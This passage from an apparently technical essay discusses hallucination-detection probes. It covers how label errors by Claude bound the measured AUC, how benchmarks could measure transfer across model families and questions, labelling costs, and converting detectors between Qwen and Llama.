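| 40% | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.81 |

This limit, which Obeso and colleagues do not calculate, follows from their figures if Claude's mistakes are unrelated to the text. An AUC of 0.90 is possible if at least 40% of the details are false, though at exactly 40% the probe would have to make no mistakes. If fewer than 40% are false, at least one assumption must be wrong.

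Claude may label ordinary answers more accurately than the texts with planted errors, although Obeso and colleagues expect the opposite because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up. Each planted text contained about nine errors, and Claude was told to judge whether each detail was right in its context. Changing someone's year of birth, for example, can make an unchanged age look wrong. If Claude flagged the age, this check would count the flag as a mistake. The problem would arise less often in ordinary answers.

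The other possibility is that the probe has learned some of Claude's habits, such as flagging obscure details that are in fact correct.

The available checks are inconclusive. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled some of the answers, the AUC rose slightly. This makes it less likely that the probe had learned quirks specific to Claude 4 Sonnet, but the two models come from the same company and may share many quirks. The human check covered only 50 details, so its 84% agreement is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%.

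A larger human check could show which explanation is right. People would judge whether a few hundred details are correct without seeing Claude's labels. Researchers would then take the details judged correct and compare the probe's scores on those Claude flagged with its scores on those Claude did not flag. If the flagged details score clearly higher, the probe is predicting Claude's mistakes. If the scores are similar, Claude is probably more accurate on ordinary text than the planted errors suggest.

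The errors that Claude never picked out do not lower the AUC, but a user would still want a detector to catch them. If Claude also misses 19% of errors in ordinary answers, a detector that catches 70% of the labelled errors has been shown to catch only about 56% of all errors. The test also ignores alarms on words outside the details that Claude picked out, so the false alarm rate in use could be higher than reported.

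### A design that separates these effects

A benchmark meant to stay useful after its original generators are replaced should include the exact prompt with any source document, the complete answer, the generator's version and the sampling settings. Others can then recompute the generators' signals and feed the text to new models. Labels should refer to character positions, not tokens. Obeso and colleagues discard any label whose text does not match the answer word for word, because Claude sometimes labelled claims that the answer did not contain. A benchmark should also mark the details that an annotator checked and found correct, so that users can tell them apart from details nobody checked.

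To measure transfer, the designers would set aside some questions and at least one whole model family, such as every Qwen model. Each detector then gets four scores:

| Test answers | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| From model families used in training | Both familiar | New questions only |
| From a new family | New family only | Both new |

The lower right score is the relevant one for someone deploying a new model on new questions. The difference between it and the score above is the loss from changing model family, and the difference between it and the score to its left shows how much familiar questions help. Questions on the same narrow topic should stay on the same side of the train-test split. A separate test that keeps the model fixed and leaves one subject out of training would show the loss from changing subject.

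A shared benchmark should report a matrix like that of Obeso and colleagues, with every reader tested on every generator, and a separate AUC for each generator and subject instead of one pooled figure. Alongside each result, it should give the scores of a detector trained on the target model's own labels and of the best detector that needs no labels.

Extending such a matrix takes less labelling than building it. Adding a sixth model to the first five creates eleven new cells. Five of them test the new model as a reader of the old answers, which already have labels. The other six all use one newly labelled sample of the new model's answers.

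To limit the influence of any one annotator, a second annotator from another developer could relabel part of each generator's answers. People could also check a random sample of each generator's answers. The organisers should keep some questions and labels private so that future models cannot train on them.

### Fresh labels and the cost of going without them

Labelling the 250 fresh answers budgeted for a new model costs about $175. At the same price, labelling the 32,000 long answers of Obeso and colleagues would cost $22,400, so each new model would add less than 1% to that cost. The small sample can also reveal problems that results on old answers would not, such as an alarm threshold that doesn't suit the new model.

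If a detector does badly on the fresh sample after being moved to another model, the old labels may still be useful. Anyone who has the labelled text can train a new probe on it, as Obeso and colleagues did for Mistral. If only the trained detector is available, they can try to convert it, which Sharma and colleagues were the first to test among the studies discussed here.

Both models read model A's answers. A linear map, fitted on the resulting LOTUS features without hallucination labels, converted model A's features to model B's. The detector trained on model B then ran unchanged on the converted features.

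| Detector moved | Questions | Without conversion | With conversion | Trained on the new model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | TruthfulQA | 0.637 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
| Qwen to Llama | TyDiQA | 0.488 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
| Llama to Qwen | TruthfulQA | 0.581 | 0.829 | 0.878 |
| Llama to Qwen | TyDiQA | 0.444 | 0.818 | 0.878 |

The conversion recovered most of the performance that the unconverted detector lost, leaving a gap of 0.02 to 0.06. This suggests that weight transfer fails mainly because models store similar information in different coordinates. Repeated questions do not explain the result, since Sharma and colleagues kept the test questions out of training for both models. The within-question AUC after conversion was also high, between 0.78 and 0.85.

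The evidence still covers only two models of similar size, short answers, and automatic labels based on similarity to a reference. The map connects compressed features, so it may not work as well on raw hidden states. But fitting it requires only shared text and access to both models, which is another reason for benchmarks to publish complete prompts and answers.

If neither retraining on old answers nor conversion works, the new model needs its own training labels. A benchmark would then be useful mainly for its questions, sources and labelling instructions, which researchers can reuse with each new model. Its old labels would be useful mostly for showing how detectors performed on older models.

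The trade-off changes when labelling needs a specialist. If a doctor takes half an hour to check an answer and charges $120 an hour, 250 answers cost $15,000. Benchmark maintainers could reserve full samples for new model families and check each smaller update with 50 answers, for $3,000 per update. With 20 details per answer, 50 answers can still show whether an old threshold gives far too many false alarms, though they may miss a small fall in AUC.
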